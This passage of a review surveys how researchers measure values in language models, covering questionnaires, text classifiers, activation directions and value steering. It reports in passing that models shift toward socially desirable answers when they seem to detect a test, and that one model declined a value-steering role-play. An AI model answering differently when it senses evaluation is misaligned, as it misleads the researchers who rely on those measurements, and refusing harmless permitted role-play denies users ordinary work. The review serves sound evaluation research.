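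Earlier studies found a very different profile. According to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), models tended to favor universalism, benevolence, conformity and security over power and achievement. Zhang and colleagues tested newer models, but even GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from the period of the earlier studies, had stimulation as its top value. So the different questions and the odd labels probably explain more of the conflict than any change in the models. A study by Zhang and Han, which *GYROval* (2026) includes in its comparison of value tests, avoids the labeling problem by giving 30 models the full Schwartz Value Survey.

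The formulas of Zhang and colleagues also don't center the scores. One of their five human types, with 24.4% of respondents, scores low on all ten values, which would be impossible with centered scores. These people may have weak values, or they may tend to choose the lower options. Similarly, a model that often picks the top of the scale would be far from the average person on many values at once. The distances between models and people therefore reflect both different priorities and different use of the scale, and the study gives no way to tell how much each contributes.

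### Whether models reproduce Schwartz's circle

Schwartz's circle describes how ratings vary from person to person. For example, people who rate power high relative to their other values tend to rate universalism low. A single respondent can't show this pattern, and neither can a model that answers the same way every time. To look for the circle in a model, researchers first have to get it to give varied answers.

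Rozen and colleagues gave the questionnaire to GPT-4, Gemini Pro and two versions each of Llama and Gemma, using five different prompts. The basic prompt contained only the questionnaire and its instructions. The other four told the model to answer as someone with a particular name, as someone of a given age, gender, occupation and hobby, as a character it had made up, or as a person who emphasizes a particular value, such as obeying all rules and laws. They call this last prompt a "value anchor".

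They collected 300 completed questionnaires for each prompt and used the correlations to draw a map of the nineteen values, much as Schwartz had done. Then they compared it with a map based on 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups. In the table, 0 means a perfect match, and the ranges cover all six models at two temperature settings, which control how random a model's output is.

| Prompt | Difference from the human map |
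|---|---|
| Basic | 0.42 to 0.92 |
| Name | 0.12 to 0.71 |
| Demographic details | 0.15 to 0.75 |
| Made-up character | 0.22 to 0.58 |
| Value anchor | 0.10 to 0.23 |

With the basic prompt, the models tended either to give almost the same answers each time or to answer inconsistently on items for the same value. Rozen and colleagues conclude that a model can't be treated as an individual with coherent priorities. With the value anchor, every model's answers came close to the human circle. Most models rated the value in the prompt and its neighbors on the circle high, and the opposite values low.

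The choice of anchors limits what this result shows. They come from another questionnaire for the same nineteen values, so the researchers supplied variation along the dimensions they were about to measure. The models added the links between values, for instance that someone who insists on obeying rules probably also cares about tradition. This shows that the models have learned something about people, but not whether the models have such priorities themselves.

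The prompts with names and demographic details are a better test because they don't mention values. Their results depended on the model. With names, Gemma 2 9B got as low as 0.12, about as good as with a value anchor, while Gemini Pro got 0.71 at the lower temperature.

The models reproduced the average human ranking of the values more easily than the circle. For many combinations of model and prompt, their ranking had a correlation above 0.8 with the human one, with benevolence near the top and dominance near the bottom. The correlation was very low for GPT-4 with the basic prompt.

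The wording of the questionnaire items could account for some of the circle. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) reports that embeddings of the items recover Schwartz's dimensions about as well as human answers do. Producing an embedding requires no ratings, so a model could get much of the structure right just by giving similar ratings to sentences with similar meanings.

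### Moral foundations by developer and by persona

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) used 116 short vignettes instead of the moral foundations questionnaire. In one, a student copies a classmate's answers on a final exam, which violates fairness. In another, an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year, which violates loyalty. Kirgis had 21 models rate how wrong each behavior was on a scale from 0 to 4 and compared the ratings with those of a nationally representative sample of Americans.

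The models ranked the foundations in roughly the same order as people did. But on average they judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. The gap was largest for loyalty, especially for OpenAI's models. Kirgis suggests this is because loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers explicitly train for, but he didn't test that explanation.

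For almost every developer, the larger and more capable models were further from the human average. The average American in one survey isn't obviously the right target for alignment, so this isn't necessarily a failure. The human ratings also come from a study published in 2015, so changes in people's opinions since then could explain some of the gap.

Kirgis also checked whether the models' scores for different foundations correlate as the theory predicts. Loyalty, authority and sanctity correlated with one another, as predicted. Care and fairness should also correlate, but care correlated strongly with authority and sanctity and not with fairness. Some models may give harsher judgments overall than others, which would raise all of these correlations. The result gives the theory only modest support as a description of models.

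Results from the vignettes and the questionnaire aren't interchangeable. In 2024, Nunes and colleagues gave both to GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, which are now long out of date, and found that the models' answers to the questionnaire's abstract questions often didn't match their judgments of the concrete cases in the vignettes. The researchers described this mismatch as moral hypocrisy.

Another early study, by Kovač and colleagues in 2023, found that the values ChatGPT expressed changed a lot with the context. Costa and colleagues measured something similar in 15 newer models. They had each model answer the original 30-item questionnaire as 100 different personas, ten times per question, which comes to 30,000 queries per model. They then calculated two quantities:

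- Robustness is 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of a persona's repeated answers to the same question, averaged over all personas and questions. It is high if the model gives the same persona the same answers each time.
- Susceptibility is the standard deviation of the personas' average answers to a question, averaged over all questions. It is high if the answers depend a lot on the persona.

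Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a robustness of about 108, some 33 times that of the least robust models, DeepSeek V3 and two versions of Grok 4. The ratio exaggerates the difference, because repeated answers varied by only about 0.3 points on the questionnaire's scale for those three models and about 0.01 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Changing the persona shifted answers by 0.66 to 1.04 points, depending on the model, so the persona mattered much more than chance variation for every model.

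One persona raised scores for authority and purity, another raised scores for loyalty and fairness, and a third lowered scores for most of the foundations. Companies that build products on a model often give it a persona, so a profile measured without one may poorly predict the answers their customers get.

A model's developer accounted for about 96% of the variation in robustness (on a logarithmic scale), but there was no clear evidence that it affects susceptibility. Costa and colleagues infer that robustness comes mainly from the later stages of training, in which developers shape a model's behavior, and susceptibility from the initial training on large amounts of text. This is plausible, but they didn't compare any model before and after a training stage. They also ran all the models at a temperature of 0.1, and robustness grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero, so the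 exact figures apply only to that setting.

### The revised questionnaire across languages and countries

Aksoy gave the revised questionnaire to four models in eight languages, 100 times per language, using the official translations. The models, all now old, were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral NeMo. Language made a statistically significant difference for all six foundations. Aksoy concludes that the models don't simply apply English moral norms in every language. But repeated runs of one model are nearly identical, unlike answers from 100 different people, so even a trivial difference between languages can be statistically significant.

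The size of the differences is more informative. Aksoy compared English, French, Spanish and Russian, which she counts as WEIRD, with Arabic, Farsi, Chinese and Japanese. In the second group, Llama and Mistral NeMo scored lower on all six foundations, and Mistral NeMo's overall average fell from 3.22 to 2.77. Some of the drop could come from the models choosing lower ratings in those languages whatever the question. GPT-4o mini's results look much more like a difference in moral priorities, because its overall average was almost the same in both groups, but in the second its care score was lower (4.27 instead of 4.64) and its equality score was higher (3.08 instead of 2.59).

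*Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (Münker, 2025) named a country in the prompt instead of changing the prompt's language. It collected 50 sets of answers from each of six models for each of 19 countries and compared them with human data. It concludes that the models understate moral differences between cultures.

His data support this for some of the models. Mistral 7B's answers differed significantly between countries on only two of the 36 statements, and Llama 3.3 70B's answers often varied too little for the test to work. But the larger Mistral model and both Qwen models showed significant differences on at least 32 statements. This doesn't show that these three models represent the countries well, because significant differences can be smaller than the real ones or go in the wrong direction.

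The reported distances from human answers are hard to interpret. Münker describes them as mean absolute differences on a scale from 1 to 5, where the largest possible gap is 4, but one of them is 4.79. He may have summed the differences across several foundations. If so, the distances can still be used to rank the models, and Qwen 2.5 7B has the answers closest to people's overall.

Münker's methods section also gets the names of the foundations wrong. It lists the six dimensions of the revised questionnaire as care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. The questionnaire has no liberty foundation, and it splits fairness into equality and proportionality, as Aksoy reports. Münker's results table uses the correct names and his appendix has the right statements, so the mistake probably didn't affect the scores. But someone who relied on the methods section would think that he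 had measured liberty, and a researcher who copied the list could easily mislabel the scores.

### Whether a score means the same thing in a model

The main objection to all of these studies is that psychologists validated the questionnaires on people. When a person says that helping others is "very much like me", the rating is evidence about their motives because psychologists have studied how such ratings relate to each other and to what people do. The same rating from a model could have different causes. For example, the model may have learned which answers sound good, or it may tend to pick the last option.

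There is a fair amount of evidence for this objection. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarizes several earlier findings, mostly from personality questionnaires:

- Dorner and colleagues found that models tend to agree with a statement and also with its opposite, which shifted scores by up to 1.5 points. Items for the same trait sometimes correlated well, yet the models' answers didn't have the factor structure that human answers have.
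- Xie and colleagues found that models refused to answer about 30% of the time, and that their scores differed by 5 to 20% between translations of the same item.
- Salecha and colleagues found that models give more socially desirable answers as they see more items, apparently because they detect that they are being tested. The shift was as large as 1.2 standard deviations and was greater in more capable models.

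The last finding is a particular problem for studies that put the whole questionnaire in one prompt, as Rozen and colleagues did.

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on questionnaires about sexism, racism and the moral foundations. The models' answers were acceptably stable when the researchers reworded the items slightly or changed the punctuation. Reversing the order of the answer options made them much less stable, although this has little effect on people. Scores on different questionnaires correlated roughly as theory predicts, but they didn't match how the models behaved in realistic tasks such as giving advice.

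Researchers also disagree about what should count as a respondent. Jung and colleagues treat each model as an individual, while Rozen and colleagues treat one model as a source of many personas. Factor analysis needs many respondents, and it isn't clear whether a hundred personas of one model or a hundred models would be the right equivalent of a hundred people. Jung and colleagues left factor analysis out for this reason.

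Defenders of the questionnaires can reply that stable, structured answers are informative whatever produces them. *AI Psychometrics* (2026) found that the answers of four GPT and Llama models passed most of the standard tests of validity, and that the newer model in each family did better than the older one. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) provides some evidence from inside the models. It identified internal directions for the ten Schwartz values that a model uses both when it expresses a value unprompted and when a prompt asks for it. These directions formed groups that largely match Schwartz's theory, so the structure isn't just a product of the questionnaire format. As with the embeddings, though, the structure may reflect how people write about values more than how the model is disposed to act.

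The reply works well for some purposes. If a developer runs the same questionnaire with the same prompts after every round of training, and the raw score for power jumps from 2 to 5, something about the model has changed. The developer should find out what, even if nobody knows exactly what the score measures. Comparisons between models are also reasonable if they still hold when the researcher rewords the items and reverses the answer options.

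Comparing models with people is much harder to justify, because the same score has to mean the same thing for both. Centering removes a general tendency to agree, but not a tendency to give socially desirable answers, which raises the scores of some values and lowers others. It may help a little to have both people and models sort statements about values instead of rating them, as *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) does. But a model that has learned which answers sound good could still put those statements first, so researchers would need evidence from outside the questionnaire to rule this out.

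## Labelling text and model answers by value

Researchers also use fixed lists of values to label text and find out which values appear in a newspaper, a political manifesto or a chatbot's ordinary answers. This avoids questionnaires, but a person or a program has to decide which values each sentence expresses.

### From a sentence to a profile

The ValueEval'24 dataset contains 74,231 sentences from news articles and political manifestos, with labels for the nineteen narrower Schwartz values. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, used its English version, most of which is a machine translation from eight other languages. One example in the annotators' guidelines is "We need to do more to protect the environment." A sentence like this goes through the following steps:

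1. An annotator marks the words that express a value and picks the value from the list, in this case universalism: nature. The annotator also records whether the text presents the value as attained or constrained. A call to protect nature counts as attained.
2. The researchers turn the labels into a row of nineteen ones and zeros, with a one for nature and zeros for everything else. Yeste and Rosso drop the distinction between attained and constrained at this point.
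3. They fine-tune a classifier on 44,758 labeled sentences. Theirs is DeBERTa, a small language model that returns a probability for each value instead of writing text.
4. Given a new sentence, the classifier assigns every value whose probability reaches a threshold, such as 0.5.
5. To get a profile, a researcher runs the classifier on many sentences and adds up the labels. One chatbot might express nature in 8% of its sentences and another in 2%.

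A judge model can replace the annotators, the classifier or both. The researcher gives it the sentence and the nineteen definitions and asks for a list of values.

These labels don't show whether the writer cares about the value. A report that a new reserve protects a forest and a report that loggers have destroyed one both get the label for nature, so a high score may only mean that a text is often about the environment. The labels also leave out how strongly a text expresses a value, which a system called VALUEFLOW scores as a number.

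Earlier datasets used other kinds of text. In 2022, Qiu and colleagues released ValueNet, a dataset of people's attitudes toward more than 20,000 short scenarios, for use in dialogue systems. The ValueEval competition used arguments in 2023, each with a premise, a conclusion and a stance, and single sentences in 2024. For the moral foundations, researchers began with dictionaries of words typical of each foundation and later had people label social media posts, as in the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus.

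### How well classifiers recognize values

The usual measure is F1. Precision (P) is the share of a classifier's labels that are correct, recall (R) is the share of the correct labels that it finds, and F1 = 2PR/(P + R). Macro-F1 averages F1 over the nineteen values, so humility, which occurs in 31 of the 14,569 test sentences, counts as much as societal security, which occurs in 1,151.

The best system that Yeste and Rosso tested combines three classifiers and has a macro-F1 of 0.332. If precision and recall were equal, about two-thirds of the labels it assigns for a typical value would be wrong, and it would miss about two-thirds of the sentences that express that value. The best English entry in the 2024 competition scored about 0.28, so progress has been slow.

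Yeste and Rosso consider it much easier to tell whether a sentence expresses any value, a task on which the F1 is about 0.73. But half of the sentences express a value, so a program that always answered yes would score about 0.67.

Most of the improvement over the competition came from lowering the threshold. With a single classifier, going from 0.5 to about 0.3 raised macro-F1 from 0.282 to 0.315. Rare values seldom get a probability above 0.5, so the higher threshold misses most of them. A profile therefore depends partly on the threshold, which has nothing to do with the text. Adding dictionaries of moral words or the preceding sentences made no clear difference to the classifier's performance.

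Some values are much easier to detect than others, and rarity is only part of the reason. Nature occurs in 2% of the test sentences but has the highest F1, at 0.578, followed by tradition at 0.466. Independent action is more common, at 3.5%, but its F1 is only 0.218. Yeste and Rosso explain this by saying that nature and tradition have distinctive vocabularies, such as "climate" and "heritage", while people express independence in many ways. If they are right, the classifier is partly recognizing topics.

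Language models did worse than the fine-tuned classifiers. The best of four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters scored 0.238, and fine-tuning it on the same sentences didn't help. These models are small and old, and current frontier models would probably do better, though it's hard to say by how much because the test measures agreement with one set of annotators.

### Errors between neighboring values

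If Schwartz's circle is right, a text about universalism should be easier to mistake for benevolence than for power. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of the ten broad values. Twenty models ranked the three values that best fit each text. Their top choice matched the reference label 68.3% of the time, and their three choices included it 89.2% of the time. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, had a top choice that matched the label 85.9% of the time.

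Of the wrong top choices, 50.9% were immediate neighbors of the reference value on the circle. If each model had used each wrong label as often as it did, but at random, the figure would have been 24.4%. Values on the opposite side accounted for 6.4% of the errors, compared with an expected 10.8%. This is strong evidence that the models tend to confuse values that are close together on the circle.

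The texts were easier to label than ordinary ones, though, because the researchers kept only those on which two other models had agreed, about a third of the texts both had labeled. Even so, when two people independently chose a value for each text, they agreed on only 62.4%. Individual people matched the reference labels 78.1% of the time, less often than Gemma did. The reference labels came from models, so this doesn't show that Gemma is better than people at identifying Schwartz's values.

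The pattern is much weaker in the ValueEval sentences. Yeste and Rosso found a correlation of only −0.18 between the distance between two values on the circle and how readily their system confused them, after adjusting for how common each value is. The difference between the tasks probably explains this. A model that must choose one of ten values can only err by choosing the wrong one. The ValueEval classifier can also miss a value, or find one in a sentence that has none, and these errors can't be measured as a distance on the circle.

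The same problem affects a follow-up study, *Beyond Independent Labels*, in which Yeste and Rosso (2026) report that 51% of a classifier's false labels were on the opposite side of the circle from every correct value, while only 19% were within two steps of a correct value. This difference may not mean that the classifier prefers opposites. For a sentence with one correct value, the two groups are the same size, with 4 of the other 18 values in each. But half of the sentences have no correct value, and Yeste and Rosso don't say how they count false labels there. If they count them all as opposite, that could account for most of the 51%.

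The evidence suggests that when a model mistakes one value for another, it often picks a neighbor on Schwartz's circle. This is expected when a continuum is divided into separate labels, since a text near a dividing line may have no single right label. Yet when the right label is universalism, standard scoring penalizes a model as much for answering benevolence as for answering power. Yeste and Rosso suggest weighting errors by their distance on the circle, which would be fairer.

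Several of the confusions in the Russian texts ran mostly in one direction, so blurry boundaries can't explain all the errors. The models labeled 29.5% of the universalism texts as benevolence, but only 2.9% of the benevolence texts as universalism. They also mistook tradition for conformity far more often than the reverse (13.7% versus 2.3%). However, they confused stimulation and hedonism at similar rates in both directions.

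The prompt may be partly responsible, because Chetvergov and colleagues gave the models the names of the values without definitions. In everyday language "benevolence" includes kindness to strangers, which Schwartz counts as universalism, so the models may have used the everyday meaning. When Yeste and Rosso added one-line definitions to their prompts, three of the four language models improved.

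Errors in one direction are a particular problem for profiles because they don't cancel out. Universalism was the reference label for 10% of the Russian texts, but the models gave that label in only 5.8% of their answers. A profile built from those answers would show universalism as little more than half as common as it was.

In their follow-up study, Yeste and Rosso tried to use the circle to improve the labels. They kept a trained classifier but changed how it turns probabilities into labels. Instead of comparing each value with its threshold separately, the program picks the set of labels with the highest total score:

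score = Σ uₖ + Σ (0.1 Nᵢⱼ − 0.2 Oᵢⱼ)

Here uₖ is the amount by which the log-odds of value k exceed its threshold. The second sum covers every pair of values in the set. N is positive for values within two steps of each other and largest for immediate neighbors, and O is 1 for values on opposite sides. The program is therefore more likely to assign neighboring values together, and it assigns opposite values together only when the evidence is stronger. For a sentence about raising women's retirement age, the original classifier assigned power, benevolence and universalism. The new procedure kept only power, which was the annotators' label.

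However, it changed the labels of only 2.45% of the sentences, and macro-F1 stayed at about 0.29. The labels fit the circle slightly better on a measure that Yeste and Rosso devised, and this gain disappeared when they put the values in a random order. But the measure itself uses Schwartz's order, so it favours a procedure that follows that order. The penalty also discourages the correct labels for sentences that express opposing values, such as a call to protect free speech without endangering public order.

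### Readers who see different values in the same post

All of these scores treat one set of labels as correct. In *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025), 1,079 Americans rated how strongly 5,211 posts from X (formerly Twitter) express each of the nineteen values, on a scale from 0 to 6. Each post typically had six raters. Although all the raters had completed a short training and passed a test, the average rank correlation between two people who rated the same post was only 0.20.

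One post pointed out that not all disabilities are visible. The raters agreed that it expresses concern for equality and has nothing to do with tradition, but they disagreed a lot about whether it expresses humility. Some saw it as a reminder to be humble about the conclusions we draw about other people.

The correlation somewhat exaggerates the disagreement. Most ratings are 0, so if two people each find one value in a post, but not the same one, their correlation is about −0.05 even though they agree on the other seventeen values. Epstein and colleagues also had to leave out cases where a rater found no value, including some where the raters agreed perfectly.

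Still, much of the disagreement doesn't seem to come from carelessness. For 8 of the 19 values, how strongly people held a value predicted whether they saw it in a post. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to see several of the values, including hedonism and humility.

Without further training, GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.165 with those of individual raters, who agreed more with each other than with the model. Fine-tuning it on the average ratings of 600 posts with high agreement raised the correlation to 0.294. Epstein and colleagues then added each person's answers to 25 calibration questions, which raised it to 0.334. Since a person's answers about some posts help predict their ratings of others, part of the disagreement must come from stable differences between readers. A dataset with one correct label per sentence leaves out these differences, and a classifier's low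 F1 may reflect the labels as much as the classifier.

### How the response format and the scorer change a profile

Several systems label language model answers by value. Value FULCRA (Yao and colleagues, 2024) predicts a complete answer's score on each Schwartz value. Generative Psychometrics for Values, by Ye and colleagues, first extracts from a text the "perceptions" that may involve values. The ValueLlama model then judges the relevance and valence of each perception. On a 200-item test, it got 90% of the relevance judgments and 91.5% of the valence judgments right.

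Value Portrait, by Han and colleagues, has 104 situations with five ready-made responses each, and links every response to the value profiles of human respondents. A response counts toward benevolence if people who score high on benevolence tend to favor it, whatever values its wording expresses.

In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) tested whether different ways of questioning a model produce the same value profile. They used 5,144 situations, including those from Value Portrait, and 35 model configurations, 15 of them without chat training. Each model rated ready-made responses one at a time, chose between pairs of responses in both orders, and wrote its own answer. The researchers then used ValueLlama to turn the results into profiles of the ten values.

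Profiles from ratings and from choices were fairly similar, with a median rank correlation of 0.73 across the 17 configurations with complete data. Profiles from free answers correlated at only 0.43 with those from ratings and 0.50 with those from choices. For example, GLM-4.7's two highest values were stimulation and benevolence in its ratings, self-direction and benevolence in its choices, and security and achievement in its free answers.

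Chetvergov and colleagues also gave the models a 40-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire. For the 14 configurations they could compare, the questionnaire profile had almost no correlation with the one from free answers (0.04). This suggests that the questionnaire is a poor predictor of the values a chatbot will express in conversation.

The scorer could have caused some of the mismatch. ValueLlama detected no value in nearly half of the free answers, and no configuration had enough scored answers to meet the researchers' own standard for comparing profiles. The researchers therefore scored the same free answers in four other ways. The last column of the table shows how often each method chose the same top value as sentence-by-sentence labelling with DeBERTa.

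| Scoring method | Answers with any value | Answers with several values | Same top value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueLlama, on extracted perceptions | 53.1% | 26.4% | 31.3% |
| DeBERTa, on extracted perceptions | 96.3% | 0.3% | 58.8% |
| DeBERTa, sentence by sentence | 97.1% | 1.1% | (baseline) |
| DeBERTa, on the whole answer | 97.1% | 12.6% | 82.2% |
| Value FULCRA | 97.1% | 95.7% | 32.1% |

Value FULCRA detects several values in almost every answer, while DeBERTa usually detects just one. Part of the difference is that DeBERTa only detects whether a value is present, whereas ValueLlama and Value FULCRA also score whether the text supports or opposes it. An answer that criticizes the pursuit of power can therefore score high for power with one method and negative with another.

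To see which method was most accurate, the researchers had three people label 200 of the answers. Value FULCRA came closest to the majority label, with an F1 of 0.81, but the researchers could compare it on only 91 answers. The three people agreed only moderately with each other, with a kappa of about 0.4. None of the five methods matched Value Portrait's own links between responses and values, and the typical correlation with those links was near zero. Chetvergov and colleagues attribute this to a difference in what is measured, since the values a text expresses needn't be those of the people who like it.

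The models' choices were more consistent than their profiles in that all 17 configurations with enough data strongly preferred their own earlier answer to the ready-made ones. The position of an option also affected the choices in all 18 configurations where the researchers could test this, so a study that shows each pair in only one order may be measuring position as well as values.

### Grading clinical answers by four principles

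Researchers can also label text by duties. *PRINCIPLISMQA* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is a test of medical ethics built around four principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress popularized in 1979: respect for a patient's autonomy, non-maleficence, beneficence and justice. The last three share their names with duties on Ross's list, though justice here means fair access to care rather than happiness in proportion to what people deserve.

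The test has 2,182 multiple-choice questions about the principles and 1,466 open-ended cases from the *AMA Journal of Ethics*. In one case, doctors could reasonably either discharge a patient or restrain them. For each case, language models extracted the key points from the journal's expert commentary, and medical experts checked those points. A judge model then scores an answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on each point. An answer that covers three of four points fully and the other partly would score 3.5 out of 4, or 87.5%. The four principles organize the test, but open-ended answers are scored on how well they cover the points in the commentaries.

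OpenAI's o3, now an old model, did best, with 74.4% on the multiple-choice questions and 80.7% on the open-ended cases. On the multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1 scored 51.2% on beneficence and at least 78.5% on each of the other principles. On the cases, it scored 71.8% on beneficence, about the same as on the others. The results therefore support Hong and colleagues' conclusion that models do worst on beneficence for the multiple-choice questions, but not their claim that this is especially true of the cases.

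The scores for cases provide little information about individual principles, because about 58% of the cases involve more than one principle and the principle labels apply to whole cases. A case about autonomy and beneficence presumably counts toward both, even if the model discussed only autonomy.

Three clinicians who graded a sample of answers had an intraclass correlation of 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement. The judge model's correlation with their average was 0.71, which Hong and colleagues describe as slightly better than the human consensus. But an average is less noisy than one person's grades, so it is easier to agree with. Epstein and colleagues also found that people agreed more with the average rating of a post (0.26) than with another individual (0.20). The clinicians' agreement is quite good, probably because checking an answer for specific points is easier than deciding which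 values it expresses.

### Moral foundations in a model's activations

Researchers have also looked for the moral foundations in models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Yu, Yi and colleagues examined 14 open models in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (January 2026), using about 200 short scenarios for each of the original five foundations. To find a direction for care, they averaged a model's activations for the care scenarios and subtracted the average for other scenarios, such as violations of ordinary social norms.

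They then tested the directions on posts from the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus. If the care direction captures what people mean by care, posts that people labeled as care should score higher on it than other posts. This held for all five foundations in all seven models without chat training, at least in the layer that best separated the two groups of posts. Some of the differences were small. The researchers report that a post with the matching label would outscore another post more than 55% of the time in every case, where 50% is chance. Chat training strengthened some of the directions and weakened others.

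Yu and colleagues also found that adding a foundation's direction to a model's activations raised the model's score for that foundation on the revised moral foundations questionnaire, and subtracting the direction lowered the score. The change was roughly proportional to the amount added in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. This is good evidence that models learn from ordinary text to distinguish the foundations, and that they use the distinction when they answer moral questions.

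The separate directions don't support moral pluralism over Gray's view that people understand all immorality as harm, although Yu and colleagues argue that they do. Subtracting averages gives a direction for any category someone chooses, so sorting the scenarios by Curry's seven rules of cooperation would have given seven directions. To show that the five foundations divide morality better, the researchers would have to compare them with rival lists. They also kept only Reddit posts with a single, confident label, which excludes posts where the foundations overlap. Gray could also accept all five directions, because harm to a child and harm to a nation involve different subjects and different words, even if people condemn both as harm.

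The study also contains evidence against treating the five foundations as basic units. Yu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, programs that break activations into many narrower features, and found separate features within care for physical suffering and emotional distress. In 17 of 20 comparisons, steering a model with the ten features closest to a foundation changed its answers at least as much as steering with the foundation's single direction. The number of moral concerns researchers find in a model therefore depends on how finely they divide its activations.

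## Steering answers by listed values and inferring values from choices

A developer can also use a list of values to adjust a chatbot's answers, for example to give tradition more weight for one user than for another. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this with four lists at once: Schwartz's values, the moral foundations, Ross's seven duties and a list of human rights. The rights follow Karel Vasak's three "generations": civil and political rights; economic, social and cultural rights; and rights of whole groups, such as self-determination.

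The system has three parts. An embedding model turns a text into numbers that represent the values it expresses. A database holds texts with scores for how strongly they express each value. A steering procedure prompts a model to express a value at a chosen intensity and checks the answer against the database.

### One embedding for four lists

Kim and colleagues took their texts from existing datasets. Kaleido, the model from *Value Kaleidoscope*, supplied candidates for a set of plainly worded values. They arranged each list as a tree. In Schwartz's tree, openness to change branches into values such as self-direction, which branches into thought and action. Ross's tree has one level, with seven duties. Seven language models voted on which branch to assign to each text. A branch was chosen if it got at least five votes or led by two. Otherwise the models voted again with a neutral option,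 and people decided the cases still unclear.

In the first stage of training, the embedding model learned to place texts close together if they share a branch and both support or both oppose the value. In the second, it learned to connect the four lists through 274 shared situations, such as lying to protect someone's feelings. In the finished embedding, care is close to Ross's beneficence, and authority is close to conformity and security.

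### Scoring intensity by ranking texts

The obvious way to measure intensity is to ask a model for a number. Kim and colleagues tried this with 10,000 texts for each Schwartz value, which several models rated from −10 (strongly opposes) to 10 (strongly supports). The models often disagreed about whether a text supports or opposes the value at all. Kim and colleagues therefore had models rank texts against each other and used the Plackett-Luce model, a standard statistical model of rankings, to turn the rankings into scores. It gives each text i a hidden intensity θᵢ, and the probability of ranking k texts in the order π₁, π₂, …, πₖ is

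P(π) = ∏ⱼ₌₁ᵏ exp(θ_πⱼ) / [exp(θ_πⱼ) + … + exp(θ_πₖ)]

Each factor is the probability that a text comes next, out of those not yet ranked. For example, three invented texts about benevolence could describe someone nursing a sick friend for a week (A), someone lending a neighbor a ladder (B) and someone ignoring a friend's call for help (C). If exp(θ) is 6 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C, then A comes first with probability 6/10 and B comes next with probability 3/4, so the order A, B, C has a probability of 0.45. The reverse order has a probability of 1/10 × 3/9, or about 0.03.

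In practice, the models supply the rankings, and a program finds the intensities that make those rankings most likely. If the models almost always put A ahead of B, A gets a much higher score, and if they split evenly, the two get the same score. To build the database, Kim and colleagues had models compare two texts at a time, because this was more accurate than ranking five.

The table compares the two methods. The human labels come from ValueNet, the dataset by Qiu and colleagues.

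| | Direct rating | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between models' scores for the same text | 12.6 | 2.1 |
| Texts whose score changes sign between models | 48% | 29% |
| Average change in score when the prompt is reworded | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Agreement with ValueNet on whether a text supports the value | 82.5% | 86.8% |
| Agreement with ValueNet on which of two texts supports it more | 77.4% | 84.2% |

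The drop in variance probably exaggerates the improvement. Kim and colleagues rescale the intensities for each value so that the most extreme text gets 10 or −10. With thousands of texts, most scores are likely to end up near zero, where they differ less between models. The sign changes are better evidence, since scores near zero would, if anything, change sign more easily. Ranking is clearly the better method, but models still give different signs for nearly a third of the texts.

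In a separate study with 25 people, human ratings differed from the database scores by 1.4 points on average, compared with 2.1 to 4.2 points for direct ratings by four individual models. People agreed with the database on 85.3% of pairs, and the pairs where they disagreed with it tended to have similar scores.

The scores have no natural zero, because the rankings show only how texts compare and adding the same amount to every θ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Kim and colleagues set zero at the average of the texts they chose for each value. They tried to include as many opposing texts as supporting ones, but the average text may still not be neutral. They also told the models to rank an unrelated text above one that opposes the value. A score near zero can therefore mean that the value isn't relevant to the text, or that the text both supports and opposes it.

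Kim and colleagues fit the model separately for each value, and they warn that the scores aren't on a common scale. If one text scores 6 for benevolence and another scores 6 for power, they don't necessarily express those values equally strongly. This matters to anyone who wants to trade one value off against another.

### Steering toward a target

Kim and colleagues steer a model toward one of four targets: −2 (strongly rejects the value), −1 (slightly rejects it), +1 (slightly values it) and +2 (strongly values it). They extend the "value anchor" prompt of Rozen and colleagues. For example, they might tell a model to answer as a person who strongly values the welfare of people close to them. A second version of the prompt contains three texts from the database with suitable scores, and the model has to infer the person's values from them.

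The tests covered ten models, 500 questions from five datasets and 32 values: twelve from Schwartz (the original ten plus humility and face), six moral foundations including liberty, Ross's seven duties and seven groups of rights. Gemma 3 scores each answer by ranking it among five texts from the database, then repeats this with two more sets of texts. The effect of steering is the difference between the steered answer's score and the score of the tested model's ordinary answer.

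One question is whether to donate a large sum to charity or spend it on a luxury the person has been saving for. When told to strongly reject benevolence, the well-being of people close to them, seven of the ten models kept the money. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to play the role, Phi-4 suggested splitting the money, and Qwen3 donated it, partly to spite the people it was close to. The instruction didn't cover the welfare of strangers, which belongs to universalism, the neighboring value on Schwartz's list. A person could care little about their family and still want to fund famine relief. Most of the models evidently assumed that someone who rejects benevolence also rejects universalism.

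Grok 4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 were the easiest to steer. Claude Sonnet 4 and Phi-4 were the hardest, especially when told to reject benevolence or universalism. Claude's refusals probably explain much of its result, but Phi-4 rarely refused and mostly gave moderate answers anyway. Newer models have replaced most of the ten, so the ranking is less useful now than the differences between values:

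- Conformity hardly moved in either direction, and neither did several of the moral foundations.
- Hedonism and most of the rights were easy to strengthen but hard to weaken.
- Security was already strong in the models' ordinary answers, so steering mostly weakened it.
- Many of the other Schwartz values, and many of the duties, moved in both directions.

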